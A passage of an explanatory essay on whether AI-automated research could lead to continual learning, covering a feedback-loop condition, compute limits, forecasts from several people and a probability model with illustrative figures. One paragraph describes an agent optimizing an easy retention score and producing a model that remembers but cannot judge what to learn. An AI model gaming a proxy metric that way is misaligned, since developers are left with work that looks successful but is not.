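Kokotajlo's forecast relies on a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up research and faster research produces better AI. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop would sustain itself, meaning that progress would keep accelerating without more researchers or computing power. They measure AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, and derive the condition

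*r* × *g* × 6.5 > 1

Here *r* is the percentage by which algorithms become more efficient when research effort grows by 1%, and *g* is the proportional rise in research effort that one more point on the index brings. The 6.5 is the number of points gained when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that *r* is about 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. One more point would then have to raise research effort by at least 15%.

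They compare this with a rough estimate of *g*. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model that Anthropic released alongside Claude Code in early 2025. Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them about four times as productive by the spring of 2026. If the early tools gave no speed-up, productivity grew by a factor of

4^(1/16) = 1.09

for each point, or 9%. A gain of 15% per point would have made staff more than nine times as productive over the same period. Cunningham and colleagues also think the reported fourfold gain is probably too high. A twofold gain would give only about 4% per point.

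So the loop probably doesn't sustain itself yet, but *g* may be rising. GPT-5 helped researchers much more than GPT-1 did, and the next few points could help more than the last few. The calculation also relies on uncertain estimates, some made before coding agents became widespread. Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The indirect route doesn't require one. If research on continual learning went twice as fast and stayed at that speed, six years of work would take three. Kokotajlo's date needs a much stronger effect, and limited computing power may prevent it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's 2024 research computing went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. If a project spends 40% of its time waiting for experiments to run, speeding up everything else can make it at most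 2.5 times as fast. To go 4.5 times as fast, it could spend no more than 22% of its time waiting. Better AI researchers could loosen this limit by choosing experiments that need less computing power.

In a survey METR published in August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that a measure of AI progress combining computing power and better algorithms would grow three times as fast by 2029. Skilled forecasters gave a median of 8%. Both groups answered before the rapid rise in AI-led research at Anthropic.

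### Would the research find continual learning?

Faster research might improve the wrong abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad ones, which make it useful in the rest of the economy. AI could become extremely good at the narrow work without getting much better at learning in unfamiliar settings. They use a simple model to show how such progress can stall. If training requires two processes that each take half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them, making that process ten times as efficient reduces the total computing power needed to 55% of what it was. Even if that process needed no computing power at all, the total would only halve.

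Continual learning could be the part of AI that is hard for AI agents to improve. In *Teaching AI to learn*, Transformer reports computer scientist Bing Liu's view that a model with human-level learning would have to collect its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it was trying to solve, and add new knowledge without losing the old. Only the last is easy to score, by measuring the model's accuracy on old tasks. An agent that optimized this score might produce a model that remembered everything its developer taught it but could not tell what was worth learning.

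Testing also takes time. To find out whether a model still improves in its sixth month in an office, researchers have to wait six months or simulate the job. They can run many trials at once, but one trial has to finish before they can use its results to design the next. An agent could run thousands of short tests such as *Continual Learning Bench*, but the evidence that their results carry over to long jobs is weak.

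Cunningham and colleagues also describe how the indirect route could succeed by accident. An AI system trying only to raise benchmark scores might discover a very efficient learning algorithm that updates a model's weights during use, and narrow progress would then quickly become broad. Transformer reports that Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, thinks the field may be only three to five big papers away from solving continual learning. If he is right, AI might not have to invent much, and faster engineering could be enough to find and test those ideas.

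### What the forecasts assume

Forecasts of automated research and forecasts of continual learning are easy to confuse, because several of them give dates around 2028.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Assumption about continual learning |
|---|---|---|
| Sholto Douglas | A satisfying solution to continual learning in 2026 | Researchers find it directly |
| Patel, June 2025 | Even odds of human-like learning on the job by 2032 | It takes years of further research |
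| Kokotajlo, 2025 | Even odds of the same by the end of 2028 | Automated research finds it |
| Greenblatt, 2025 | Radical change around 2032 | AI automates research before it matches human sample efficiency |
| OpenAI, 2026 | An automated AI researcher by March 2028 | None stated |
| Jack Clark of Anthropic, 2026 | A 60% chance by the end of 2028 of AI that could build its successor alone | None stated |

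OpenAI and Clark could both be right even if nobody solves continual learning, because an automated researcher and the successor it builds could both have fixed weights. Heaven reports in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, does not expect systems as smart as people in every way by 2028, but argues that AI needn't be that smart to transform the world. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has also described a future in which people keep control of the direction of research while companies of 100 do the work of 10,000 or more. That would be an enormous change in AI research even if AI still couldn't replace Patel's video editor.

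### A forecast in three parts

The chance of human-like learning on the job by a given date depends on both routes. Let *D* be the probability that researchers solve the problem directly. If they don't, let *a* be the probability that AI without continual learning automates most AI research, and *b* the probability that this research then finds the solution in time. The probabilities are

direct route = *D*

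indirect route = (1 − *D*) × *a* × *b*

neither = 1 − *D* − (1 − *D*) × *a* × *b*

The table applies this to the end of 2030, using invented figures to show how the answer depends on what kind of job AI research is.

| | Research is like coding | Research is like the editor's job |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route (*D*) | 20% | 20% |
| AI automates most research (*a*) | 60% | 15% |
| That research finds the solution in time (*b*) | 60% | 40% |
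| Indirect route | 29% | 5% |
| Either route | 49% | 25% |
| Neither | 51% | 75% |

The direct route has the same chance in both columns, but the total is nearly twice as high in the first. Someone who thinks the two views are equally likely would average the totals and get 37%. For the total to reach 50% with *D* at 20%, *a* × *b* would have to be 37.5%, or about 61% for each step if both are equally likely.

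If agents began to produce papers that Kirgis and colleagues' reviewers would accept, *a* should rise. That would be weaker evidence for *b*, because a publishable paper on personas is much easier to produce than a new way of learning. If an agent discovered a method that kept improving a model over months of varied work, both *a* and *b* should rise sharply.

"Neither" also covers very different outcomes. In the coding column, there is a 19% chance (0.8 × 0.6 × 0.4) that AI automates most research but does not find human-like learning by the end of 2030. The automated researchers might still produce fixed-weight models that have much better judgment and use notes much better. Those models could do many jobs that today's cannot, so an employer might get a satisfactory worker even if nobody has solved continual learning.
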